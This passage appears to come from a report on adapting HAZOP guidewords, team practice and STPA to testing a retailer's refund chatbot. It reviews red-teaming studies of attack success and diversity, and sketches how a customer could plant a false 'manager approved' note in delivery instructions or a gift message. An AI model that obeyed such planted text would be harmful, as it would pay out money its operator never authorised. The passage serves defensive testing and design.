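As the instructions became more specific, attack success fell for two of the harms, and for the third it fell and then recovered. Feffer and colleagues suggest this may be because naming a severe harm can trigger the target model's refusals, and because a narrow goal can leave the attacker with fewer ideas. The overall differences are small, and each level of specificity was tested with only 15 versions of the instructions, so the evidence is weaker than the thousands of attacks would make it seem. Some models showed much larger changes than the average. On one older Mistral model, success for loss of autonomy dropped from 23.8% to 9.7% as the instructions became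 more specific.

Other features of the instructions were associated with larger differences in attack success. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones. But the researchers did not vary examples and definitions independently. Every version of Anthropic's instructions, for instance, was the same on both counts, so the comparison is between five documents that differ in many other ways. The patterns did recur when a more powerful commercial model wrote the attacks.

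It is unclear how much of this would apply to the retailer. The refusals that made the more specific attacks less successful come from safety training against serious harm, and a polite request for a 60-dollar refund is unlikely to trigger them. Examples seem more likely to help the retailer's testers, since they give testers something to imitate. But imitation could also reduce the variety of attacks, and the experiment measured only their success.

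The sample attacks in the paper's appendix hint that variety fell as instructions became more specific. At the low level, attacks on autonomy dealt with surveillance, privacy settings and an assistant that refuses to let users edit their own text. At the high level, nearly all of them were about copying books, brands or designs, because the more specific instructions were about intellectual property. One specific instruction narrows the search, but a guideword study supplies dozens of them, aimed at different places. A more relevant test would have pooled the attacks from the specific instructions to see how wide a range they covered together, but the experiment did not do this.

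It does support one argument for planning, because changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model did (1.31). Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise cannot show that a harm is absent if nobody told the testers to look for it. Similarly, a HAZOP cannot show that a node is free of hazards if the team leaves it out.

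### Variety against success

Automated red-teaming produces enough attacks to measure variety and success together, and one often rises as the other falls. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, one language model learned to attack another and received a reward only when an attack succeeded. The experiment compared eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests before and after training. Across three runs, the attacker kept 61% to 63% of its original variety, measured by how much the attacks differed in meaning, while its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

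In two of the three runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level and clearly declined only in the second half of training. In a shorter experiment, the reward might have appeared to increase variety.

Human testers are not trained in this way, but a bonus for each success gives them a similar reason to repeat what works. *STAR* paid participants for their time so that they had no reason to rush. Any future trial should pay testers in its open-ended half the same way, or it would partly measure the effect of the bonus.

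*RedTopic* compares automated methods that start from a list of harmful topics with methods that choose their own. The methods with a list covered more topics but succeeded less often. The methods that chose their own topics became repetitive. When they attacked GPT-4o, one wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins, even though the second was explicitly rewarded for varied wording.

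The paper's own method directly rewards variety of topic and places each attack in an everyday situation taken from real internet posts. The paper reports that this exposes 50% more distinct weaknesses in every 100 attempts. That slightly overstates the result, because the measure is the success rate multiplied by the average distance between the topics of successful attacks, not a count of weaknesses. Replacing the everyday situations with bare topic names made the attacks more varied, but far fewer succeeded. A tester who receives only the words "part of" and "authorisation" might have the same trouble, so turning each deviation into a concrete situation is worth the effort.

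Some methods get more successes without losing variety. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started with a library of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 ways of presenting them. An earlier method had combined the two at random. Zymet and colleagues added a small program that learned which combinations were likely to work, and tried it at a gentle setting that kept exploring and an aggressive one that concentrated on past successes. These are the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, an older open model from Meta:

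| Choice of combination | Successes | Different requests among the successes | Average similarity of successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Gentle learning | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive learning | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the gentle one, but they covered about 270 fewer requests and were more alike. The gentle setting had more successes than random choice and covered more requests, with almost no change in similarity. The pattern was similar but milder for the smaller Mistral-7B. The gentle setting raised its success rate from 25% to 36% with no loss of variety, while the aggressive setting raised it to 57% but made the attacks more alike. The ranking depends on what one counts, though, since the aggressive setting against Llama succeeded with 2,933 different ways of presenting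 a request, about twice as many as the gentle one.

All three versions used the same library, so the experiment didn't test whether having a library helps. The results do suggest that the retailer could run every deviation in its grid a few times, then move some of the remaining attempts to the cells that produced failures, while still occasionally retesting the others.

### Listing the outcomes first

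*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) is the automated study most like a guideword exercise. It tests agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. The method first divides a broad category, such as "leak private information", into specific bad outcomes, like "leak a password" or "leak a social security number". It then writes several tests for each outcome. A HAZOP team likewise names deviations before thinking about how to test them.

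The study separated the effects of the steps, which few others have done. For each of 16 agents and four risk categories, a language model wrote 30 tests in one of three ways, and the researchers counted the different sequences of tool use in the tests.

| Way of writing the 30 tests | Different sequences of tool use |
| --- | --- |
| Directly from the risk category | 15.6 |
| Six outcomes first, then five separate tests for each | 18.3 |
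| The same, but with earlier tests for that outcome in view | 28.4 |

Listing the outcomes added fewer than three sequences, while showing the model its earlier tests and asking for something different added about ten. Counting sequences probably understates the value of listing outcomes, which should mainly increase the variety of outcomes rather than the variety of routes to them. Zhou and colleagues report that the full method produced about 2.5 times as many kinds of outcome as simpler methods.

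Both counts cover tests that the model wrote, before anyone ran them, so they do not show that the extra variety uncovered more failures. The third method also had an unfair advantage because its instructions asked for the same kind of variety that the researchers counted. Finally, a language model that writes each of 30 tests without seeing the others will repeat itself in ways that a person who remembered the earlier tests would not.

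The researchers also gave the attacker a fixed sequence of steps for improving a failed attack: understand the test, work out why earlier attempts failed, choose an approach, and decide how to apply it. With this structure, the success rate of the large model DeepSeek-R1 rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points on tests that the agents had initially refused. The steps guided the attacker's work on a single target, so they improved attacks on that target rather than widening the range of attacks.

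Human teams could copy the more successful of these steps with little effort. A guideword table already shows every earlier deviation, but testers who turn its rows into live tests often work alone, and two people given neighbouring rows could easily write the same conversation. The retailer could keep a shared list of the situations already tried and ask testers to choose a different route each time. An open-ended team could use the same list, so if a trial gave it only to the guideword team, the list's effect would be wrongly attributed to the guidewords.

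## Who should apply the guidewords, and does it matter?

ICI compared design reviews across the company and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who was in the team, according to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, the UK Ministry of Defence's guide to the method. ICI then asked its specialists in working methods to devise a formal procedure that would depend less on who used it, and to hand it over to the engineers.

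The procedure reduced the problem at best. The two hospital groups in the study by Shebl and colleagues also used a formal method and still listed mostly different risks.

### Separating the words from the people

A company that adopts guidewords usually also changes who does the testing, bringing together people with different jobs. If the new group finds more failures than the old testers did, the change of people may explain the whole difference.

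A trial could separate the two effects by using mixed teams and teams of only designers, and giving guidewords to half of each kind. Suppose the designers find 20 failures without the guidewords and 30 with them, while the mixed teams find 35 and 37. The guidewords would then be making up for missing expertise, as ICI hoped, and the retailer could give them to whoever was free. If the designers instead went from 20 to 21 and the mixed teams from 35 to 50, the guidewords would help only people who know enough to answer the questions they raise, and the retailer should focus first on choosing the team. This second pattern is plausible, since the ICI operators did not know that their tank's vent was too small.

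### Four people and one missing refund

One deviation at the retailer's refund node is that the assistant promises a refund but never sends it. Four people in a hypothetical session might each notice something different about this failure.

The designer knows that the model writes its reply and contacts the payment service in separate steps, so the customer may still see a promise of a refund when the payment has failed. Someone from the refunds desk knows that staff tell customers to allow five working days for the bank, so nobody investigates a complaint until the sixth. A payments specialist points out that the retailer's records show "pending" both when a bank is slow and when the request never arrived. A regular customer says she would close the chat as soon as she read the promise, and would have no copy of it a week later.

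Working alone, the designer could have found the cause, but probably not the reasons it might go unnoticed. Combining the remarks also shows a new problem: if the refunds desk gives up waiting and pays by hand, but the first request was only delayed, the customer gets the money twice.

In *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018) review research on how groups produce ideas. They find that mixed expertise can make a group more creative, but that members who think very differently may struggle to understand and build on one another's ideas. They recommend the smallest group that includes the necessary expertise.

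Experts can also discourage everyone else from contributing. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes an earlier experiment by Collaros and Anderson in which groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others had done this kind of work before, and the most when nobody had heard anything about experts. Members who believed experts were present said they felt more reluctant to speak. Diehl and Stroebe note that these members may also have thought their own ideas unnecessary. Either explanation is a reason for the facilitator to ask the refunds staff before the engineers.

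Users may be more useful for judging deviations than for thinking of them. In *STAR*, raters from a targeted group judged the model's answers differently from other raters, but testers from that group did not attack more successfully. The severity of a deviation depends on circumstances that a designer may not know. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly, which is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia. Likewise, a 60-dollar refund that arrives a week late is trivial to the retailer but may matter to the customer.

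### An outsider in the chair

A designer who leads the session has to ask how their own design could fail and also judge the answers. If someone suggests that the assistant might promise money and not send it, the designer can reply that the instructions forbid this and move on. An outside facilitator has less reason to accept that reply and can ask how anyone would know if the assistant did it anyway.

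Seniority makes the problem worse. The business professor Christian Terwiesch says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* that "the boss is always right" in a typical brainstorming meeting. A facilitator who manages the people in the room could therefore do as much damage as one who designed the system.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people produce fewer ideas when they expect to be judged. In one experiment, Diehl and Stroebe pooled the ideas of four people who had worked separately and expected to be assessed individually. Each foursome produced an average of 102 different ideas if its members expected only a tape recording, and 66 if they expected other people to evaluate what they said. When participants expected the group to be assessed as a whole, the averages were 82 and 78. These numbers are rough because each condition had only two foursomes,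 but they suggest recording findings in the team's name and keeping them out of performance reviews.

An outsider is more independent but knows less about the system. ASEMS warns that a leader who has not studied the process in some detail beforehand may be inefficient when most of the team already understands it. An uninformed outsider may also accept a wrong answer. For example, if the designer speaks as if the assistant's memory stored every word of a conversation when it stores only a short summary, only someone who has checked how the memory works will object.

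The retailer could reduce this drawback by giving the facilitator two days with the instructions, some customer conversations and a test copy of the assistant. The designer should still attend to answer questions. The facilitator could come from internal audit or another product's team. A consultant from the firm that built the assistant would not be independent of the design, despite coming from outside the retailer. Experience as a facilitator also seems to matter, since how completely the Indonesian oil and gas teams listed existing safeguards depended on their facilitator's experience.

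### Changing the team

Specialists come and go during a HAZOP, but replacing members at regular intervals is not a standard rule of the method.

The research that Paulus and colleagues review gives reasons both for moving people between groups partway through and for keeping groups together. Moving people can stimulate further ideas. But people who have worked together understand each other better, and in a mixed group familiarity can make them more comfortable speaking.

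In the retailer's study, continuity matters because some failures cross nodes, such as the kettle refund that the assistant forgets in a new chat. Someone who sat through both discussions could connect the two, but someone who joined for the memory node probably wouldn't. So it seems sensible to keep the facilitator, the recorder and one person who knows the whole assistant throughout a study, and to make other changes to the team between studies.

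New members would also help the retailer interpret a repeat study that finds little, as ExxonMobil's did. If people who have never seen the old table also find little, it is more likely that the system has become safer than that the team has become stale. The new members should write down their own suspicions before reading the old table.

### Talking together or listing alone

A HAZOP team does most of its thinking aloud in one room. Psychologists have tested this way of working many times, mostly with students and mostly on brainstorming, in which people produce as many ideas as they can without criticising them. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

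To test whether talking together helps people produce ideas, researchers compare a group that talks with the same number of people working separately. They pool the separate lists and count each repeated idea once. Diehl and Stroebe collected 22 such experiments. The pooled individuals did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then tried to find out why. They gave 60 psychology students, in groups of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some of the students sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group was speaking. The table gives the average number of different ideas from four people.

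| Arrangement | Ideas |
| --- | --- |
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, one speaker at a time, able to hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, one speaker at a time, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Working alone in the ordinary way | 106 |

Having to wait for a turn roughly halved the output, even for people who could not hear the others. Groups in one room talked for only 73% of the available time, so they had time to spare. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they stop producing new ones while they wait to speak. Each figure is an average of three groups, but the direction of the effect agrees with most earlier experiments.

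More ideas do not necessarily mean better ones. In the earlier experiments, individuals whose ideas were pooled always scored higher on total quality, which mostly reflects the number of ideas. Results for average quality and the number of good ideas were inconsistent. A more recent experiment, in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), compared teams that worked together throughout with teams whose members worked alone first. The average idea was better when members had started alone, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

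Groups seem to be better at working with existing ideas. The Psychologist reports a study by Nicholas Kohn and colleagues in which 108 students worked on improving their university, and groups had an advantage when the task was to combine ideas. In *Beyond Idea Generation* (2016), people developed an idea in groups or alone, and judges rated the groups' versions higher overall. In the invented session, finding the double refund likewise required combining one person's knowledge of payments with another's knowledge of the refunds desk.

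These experiments did not test HAZOP. The students had no special expertise, they were looking for solutions, and nobody gave them guidewords. A HAZOP also doesn't need a hundred causes for one deviation. But a HAZOP team has five to eight members, and in one experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe, talking groups fell further behind as they grew from five people to nine. Waiting for a turn is probably at least as harmful in a HAZOP as in the laboratory.

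The same research gives some support to HAZOP's other main feature, the division into nodes. Paulus and colleagues report that people search more deeply and reach more unusual ideas when someone breaks a problem into parts. People tend to offer the obvious ideas first, so a group given one broad question may stop before it reaches the less obvious ones.

### A session that starts in silence

The retailer could keep the meeting but have people write down their ideas individually before discussing them. *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research* describes one way to do this, the nominal group technique, for a set of workshops on fungal toxins. Everyone first writes answers to a question in silence. They then take turns reading out one answer each while a reporter writes them up, and anyone with nothing to add can pass. The rounds continue until nobody has anything left,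 and then the group starts its discussion. Each question takes 40 to 70 minutes.

At that rate, the routine would take too long for the retailer to use on every cell. The retailer could instead use it once for each parameter, with all of that parameter's guidewords on one sheet. The refund node's four parameters would take between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours 40 minutes. All 24 parameters in the study would take 16 to 28 hours, or about 100 to 170 person-hours for a team of six.

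The facilitator could save meeting time by collecting the lists beforehand. Karl Ulrich, one of the researchers in the student experiment, recommends making very specific requests, such as ten ideas from each person by Wednesday. The group could then spend the meeting connecting causes with consequences and checking safeguards. A few minutes of writing alone at the end may also help, since Paulus and colleagues found a considerable benefit from working alone after groups had exchanged ideas in writing.

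They also warn that groups choosing among ideas tend to favour feasible ones over novel ones. A HAZOP team does something similar when it dismisses a strange deviation as not credible. In a chemical plant, this saves an expensive investigation, but with a chatbot, the team can often test the deviation in less time than it would take to debate whether it is credible.

Open-ended testers could also write lists alone before they compare notes, so a trial should give both groups the same silent writing time.

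### Can a language model take a seat?

Engineers began trying language models for hazard analysis soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, using phrases such as "too early" and "stopped too soon". Fifty of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 46 contained something wrong. Five of the six answers about the simplest heater had useful content, but only 25 of the 44 about the most complicated one did.

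Later studies had language models write whole worksheets. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models (GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, Llama and Gemini) the same plant drawing and prompt, then compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards and offered little variety beyond them.

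In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) put more work into the prompts. They had a model analyse a portable system for producing water in several steps, with worked examples to follow. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues present the model as support for the early stages of a HAZOP, but advise caution in places. Their summary gives no scores, so readers can't use it to estimate how many hazards the model missed.

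Speed is no longer an obstacle to having language models apply the guidewords. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, though they did not check the rows against an industrial study. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that studies relying on prompts alone repeatedly reported missed rare hazards and generic or duplicate entries.

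The largest recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 3,000 cases from real engineering projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, described the hazard in each traffic situation and then rated the risk. When given worked examples, they were almost perfect at naming who was in danger. They were much worse at describing how the situation would lead to harm, with a best score of 0.20 out of 1, although the paper presents hazard description as the models' stronger skill.

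The models also rated risk poorly. A risk rating combines how often the situation arises, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare risk classes the same weight as common ones. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models more often made the serious error of putting hazards that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none (41.0% of the time, up from 14.9%).

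*SAFARI* covers one malfunction and uses a different method from HAZOP, and newer models will probably do better. For now, its results support letting a model suggest deviations but leaving the severity ratings to people. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* reports a much higher accuracy of 70% to 90% for risk scores on several car-system diagrams. But its workflow includes human checks, so it is hard to tell how much of that accuracy comes from the model.

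### People first, then the model

The retailer's testers can try the suggestions on a copy of the assistant and discard the invalid ones. The greater danger may be that people stop looking for problems themselves.

Siddique's theory is that engineers who start from an AI draft adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. He also expects managers who see a draft appear in minutes to allow less time for the work. He thinks these effects multiply, so if three of them each left people with 80% of their ability to find what the model had missed, together they would leave 51%. He assumes, without having measured it, that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking.

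An experiment on a related task supports the worry. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora et al., 2026), 34 students looked for unclear or contradictory statements in the written requirements for two video games. Each student worked once with ChatGPT and once without. They were less accurate with ChatGPT and no faster. Students generally improved in the second session, but those who had started with ChatGPT improved less. The participants were novices and the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a HAZOP team with a current model might do better.

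A shared tool can also make people's ideas more alike. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* (2025) describes an experiment in which people listed uses for an object, some with Google and some without. The researchers then combined the lists as if people had worked in groups of up to 20. For an umbrella, the Google users had more distinct ideas in groups of up to eight, but the people without Google had more in larger groups. For a shield, the people without Google had more at every group size. Similarly, six HAZOP team members who each consult the same chatbot before a session might bring less varied ideas than they expect.

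Siddique's preferred arrangements avoid most of these problems. People either work separately from the model and combine the results, or finish their own analysis and then ask the model what they missed. The retailer could easily ask the model for missed items after the silent writing, with the recorder marking which entries came from the model.

### When the reviewer resembles the system

A language model that reviews the retailer's assistant may be closely related to the model inside it. If both models interpret the 100-dollar limit as applying to each refund rather than each order, the reviewer will see nothing wrong with the kettle and lamp refunds and leave the cell empty.

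A second reviewer adds less the more its misses overlap with the first reviewer's. Suppose there are 100 failures and two reviewers miss 30 each. If their misses are independent, both miss about 9 of the same failures, so the second reviewer adds about 21 findings. If the second misses 24 of the 30 that the first missed, it adds only 6.

Some evidence suggests that models from different developers share weaknesses. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on readings from several safety sensors. They were nearly perfect when one reading exceeded its limit. When several readings were high but all below their limits, the models consistently gave no early warning. Their scores on these cases ranged from 0 to 0.21 on one question and 0 to 0.59 on another, so the weakness was shared but varied in severity. In *Evaluating the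 Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models all rated cybersecurity risks lower than professionals did. The professionals may have been too cautious, but if the models were wrong, averaging their ratings would not have corrected the error.

Two other studies are relevant to the question but don't settle it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, an AI hazard-analysis tool analysed its own design. With two strong Claude models, the tool recovered 18 of 21 principles for sound analysis and all 8 principles for governing the tool, while a weaker pair of models recovered 12 and 3. But the list of principles came from the same project, so the tool was not penalised for missing a hazard that the list also omitted. Wu and colleagues checked whether a Qwen model graded other Qwen models' answers differently from how GPT-5.5 graded them. The two graders agreed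 with human experts about equally well. But both graders could see the experts' answers, and it is harder to notice an omission without them.

None of these studies had a model apply guidewords to an assistant built on a related model and compared its misses with those of an unrelated model or a human team. Engineers could do this by planting faults in the retailer's test copy, including some that come from misreading the instructions, and having all three reviewers fill in the same table separately. If the related model left more of the cells for those faults empty than the unrelated one did, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot. Until someone runs such a test, choosing a reviewer from a different developer is an easy precaution, though Iqbal's results suggest that it will not always be enough.

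## Which model failures would guidewords miss?

Even a well-chosen team would miss some failures, because the HAZOP procedure itself leads people away from them. Paul Baybutt's 2015 critique of HAZOP covers both the teams and the method. *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse* (Pasman and Rogers, 2016) summarises his complaints that teams can neglect afterthoughts, become complacent and lose focus during long studies. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists his complaints about the method, including its handling of several deviations at once, its focus on deviations, the limits of the guidewords and its trouble with changes to a process.

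Pasman and Rogers agree that HAZOP results "lack completeness". All of these authors were writing about chemical plants, but the same weaknesses would affect a study of the retailer's assistant, and the assistant also faces customers who want it to fail.

### Two faults at once

A HAZOP team considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two deviations happen together. For example, the assistant might read a day-old copy of an order, which doesn't show the refund it paid this morning. This does no harm if the assistant's memory includes the refund. When the team reaches the memory node, it considers what happens if the assistant loses its memory of this morning's chat, which does no harm if the order record shows the refund. The team could mark both deviations as safe because it assumes each time that the other part works. If both happen together, the customer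 gets the money twice.

Checking every pair is impractical. The retailer's 168 cells give 168 × 167 / 2 = 14,028 pairs. At five minutes each, a team meeting six hours a day would need about 195 days. The cells also form 776,216 groups of three.

Process engineers call two independent causes occurring at the same time "double jeopardy", and some teams exclude it on principle. H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes a plant where a new coordinator found that the team had for years been discarding scenarios because they needed more than one failure. No auditor or inspector had challenged this. NOPSEMA (2022), Australia's offshore safety regulator, says hazard identification should recognise combinations of failures even when they seem highly unlikely.

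Two faults can coincide even when each is rare, although the exclusion is usually defended on the grounds that they almost never do. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, agrees that truly simultaneous independent causes are rare, at about one chance in 10,000 a year, but points out that the first fault can go unnoticed until the second arrives. Faults can also share a cause. In the institute's example, tired staff restarting a plant are 20 times as likely as usual to make an error, so two particular errors together become 400 times as likely. A busy sale could similarly slow down the retailer's order database and its payment service at the same time. Volume matters too, since a coincidence that occurs in one chat in 10,000 would happen about once a day with an assistant that handles 10,000 chats a day.

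The team doesn't need to check all 14,028 pairs. It already records the safeguards against each deviation, so it can ask what would happen if each safeguard had failed as well. With one or two safeguards for each of roughly 138 useful cells, that adds about 138 to 276 questions, one of which would expose the double refund. The institute doesn't count a deviation plus a failed safeguard as double jeopardy, so a team that excludes double jeopardy should still consider it. Baybutt had made the related point in *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis* (2013) that safeguards are themselves subject to multiple failures.

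Live tests can cover many of the remaining pairs. A test conversation with six unusual conditions, such as an expired card, a day-old record and a request in Spanish, covers 15 pairs at once. If the test fails, testers can remove conditions one by one on a test copy to find out which mattered, though this is tedious. Combined failures are therefore a gap in the table, but a smaller problem for a chatbot than for a chemical plant.

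### Harm when every part works

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars stopped a ferry system in Washington state. To prevent theft, a rental company had installed a device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device in parked cars, and nobody could get them off until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as its designers intended, so a guideword team that studied it alone might have found no deviation.

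The retailer could have the same kind of problem. Suppose its marketing system sends a 20-dollar voucher, as an apology, to anyone who returns an item. Staff on the refunds desk used to notice customers who returned items repeatedly and cancel their vouchers. The assistant does neither, and some customers start buying five-dollar mugs in order to return them. Each refund is for the right amount, goes to the right card, passes every check and arrives on time, so none of the 23 cells for the refund node describes the problem.

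Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid, instead of from deviations in parts. Analysts first state a loss, such as the retailer giving away money, and the conditions that could lead to it. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands affect, and what information comes back. Here it should include the assistant, the payment software, the marketing system and the staff. Next, the analysts ask four questions about each command. Finally, they work out why a person or system might give an unsafe command, for example because it has a false picture of the situation or because information arrives late.

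| Question | Answer for the command "issue a refund" | Closest guideword |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When would leaving it out cause harm? | The warehouse has logged a return and the customer gets nothing | No |
| When would giving it cause harm? | The refund is correct but triggers a voucher worth more than the mug | As well as, at a stretch |
| When would it be too early, too late or out of order? | The money goes out before the warehouse logs the return | Early, late, before, after |
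| When would it stop too soon or go on too long? | Does not apply to a single payment | Less, more |

A guideword study would also produce most of these answers. The second question adds to such a study here because it has the analysts consider when a *correct* refund could do harm. At the last step, they would also see that the marketing system gets no count of each customer's returns and that nobody has taken over the refunds desk's informal check, but only if they had included the marketing system in the diagram.

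*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares HAZOP with STPA on driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, for a similar length of time. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, many of them about late commands or commands in the wrong order. The main difference was that HAZOP assumes the intended behaviour is safe, while STPA can address a system that causes harm while working as designed. The comparison relies on the participants' judgement, and the teams exchanged some ideas at the start.

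The strongest evidence for STPA is a comparison with HAZOP done in 2022 on a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports the results. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, but missed that a gas supply valve needed to close when a reactor called the methanator shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

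Leveson devised STPA, so she is not neutral about it. The comparison also used a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on the fire. A fair test would also include plants where a HAZOP caught a serious problem, to see whether STPA caught it too. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, but Heikkilä and colleagues note that the handbook gives no direct references for this. Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019), in *Hazard analysis*, applied both methods to the transfer of liquefied gas between ships and concluded that STPA complements HAZOP.

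Comparisons of STPA with other methods have had mixed results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement than two older methods, but took inexperienced analysts longer. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found that STPA and failure mode and effect analysis gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project in which a talented team had applied STPA for years without getting the expected results.

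Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied STPA to a language-model chatbot that recommends walking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One hazard was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Such a recommendation could do damage even if it met every request the walker made. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the analysis, though they had no comparison group. They also found that the lists quickly became unmanageable, and they designed remedies for only three of the 50 hazards. STPA therefore doesn't avoid the problem of having too much to review.

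At the end of each node, the facilitator could borrow STPA's most useful question and ask when the model would cause harm by doing exactly what the retailer intends, and which other systems react to its actions. This adds six short discussions to the study. A full STPA seems worth the effort if several automated systems can spend the retailer's money or change the same records, but not for an assistant that only answers questions.

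### People who attack on purpose

Unlike a failing pump, an attacker can look for the weakest safeguard, learn from each refusal and try something else, and make unlikely events coincide. In the double-refund example, a dishonest customer could open a new chat to get around the assistant's memory and ask again before the order record updates. A team that had dismissed this as a one-in-10,000 coincidence would badly underestimate the risk.

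Engineers have tried to adapt HAZOP to attacks, as in the word lists from Qi and colleagues and from *SaSeVAL*. In a cyber HAZOP, engineers, plant operators and computer specialists review the computers that control a plant, one group of machines and one connection at a time. They discuss threats, known weaknesses, existing protections and physical consequences. Some companies do this after an ordinary HAZOP, so the team can consider whether an intruder could cause the dangerous events it already knows about.

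These examples show that guidewords can describe attacks, but they don't show that guidewords find more attacks than a skilled intruder would. The order of work in a cyber HAZOP is still worth copying. The retailer's team could first list harmful outcomes and then ask, for each one, who would gain from it and what that person can control.

According to Leveson, STPA doesn't need to distinguish deliberate causes from accidental ones, because analysts look for any scenario that leads to the loss. The same argument applies to guidewords. "The money goes to another customer's card" is the same deviation whether the cause is a mistake or theft, and the team can record it without knowing how a thief would do it. There are far fewer harmful outcomes to list than ways of causing them.

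Systematic analysis can sometimes find the route as well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI safety tool, and one hazard it lists is that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the tool's analysis. The retailer's equivalent is a false note in an order claiming that a manager approved a refund. The team could ask which parts of an order a customer can write in, and might list the delivery instructions and the gift message.

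But the table can't show how an attacker will respond to a new defence. If the retailer stops the assistant from reading delivery instructions, an attacker may move to the gift message, then to a product review, then to text inside a photo of a damaged item. Following that sequence takes a person who adapts as the defences change. Open-ended red-teamers are therefore better at finding ways to attack, and guidewords are more useful for choosing targets.

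### What nobody on the team can imagine

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Leveson explains that operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, which the designers and operators all believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. The ethylbenzene did react with them, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. A HAZOP team with the same belief would have had no reason to expect a dangerous reaction.

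Pasman and Rogers separate two kinds of ignorance. An "unknown known" is a scenario that the team does not recognise but other people know about. An "unknown unknown" is one that nobody anticipates. Moerdijk was at least partly an unknown known, since similar incidents had happened at other Shell installations, though they had not caused an explosion. Pasman and Rogers suggest a better mix of people, more time to think and searches of accident databases. The retailer could read about failures of other companies' assistants before the first session, and ask the model's developer what other customers have reported.

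They think only a resilient organisation can limit the damage from unknown unknowns. The retailer could cap the total the assistant pays out in an hour and give staff a quick way to switch refunds off. These measures would limit the loss from the mug scheme, a theft or something nobody has thought of, because they don't depend on knowing the cause.

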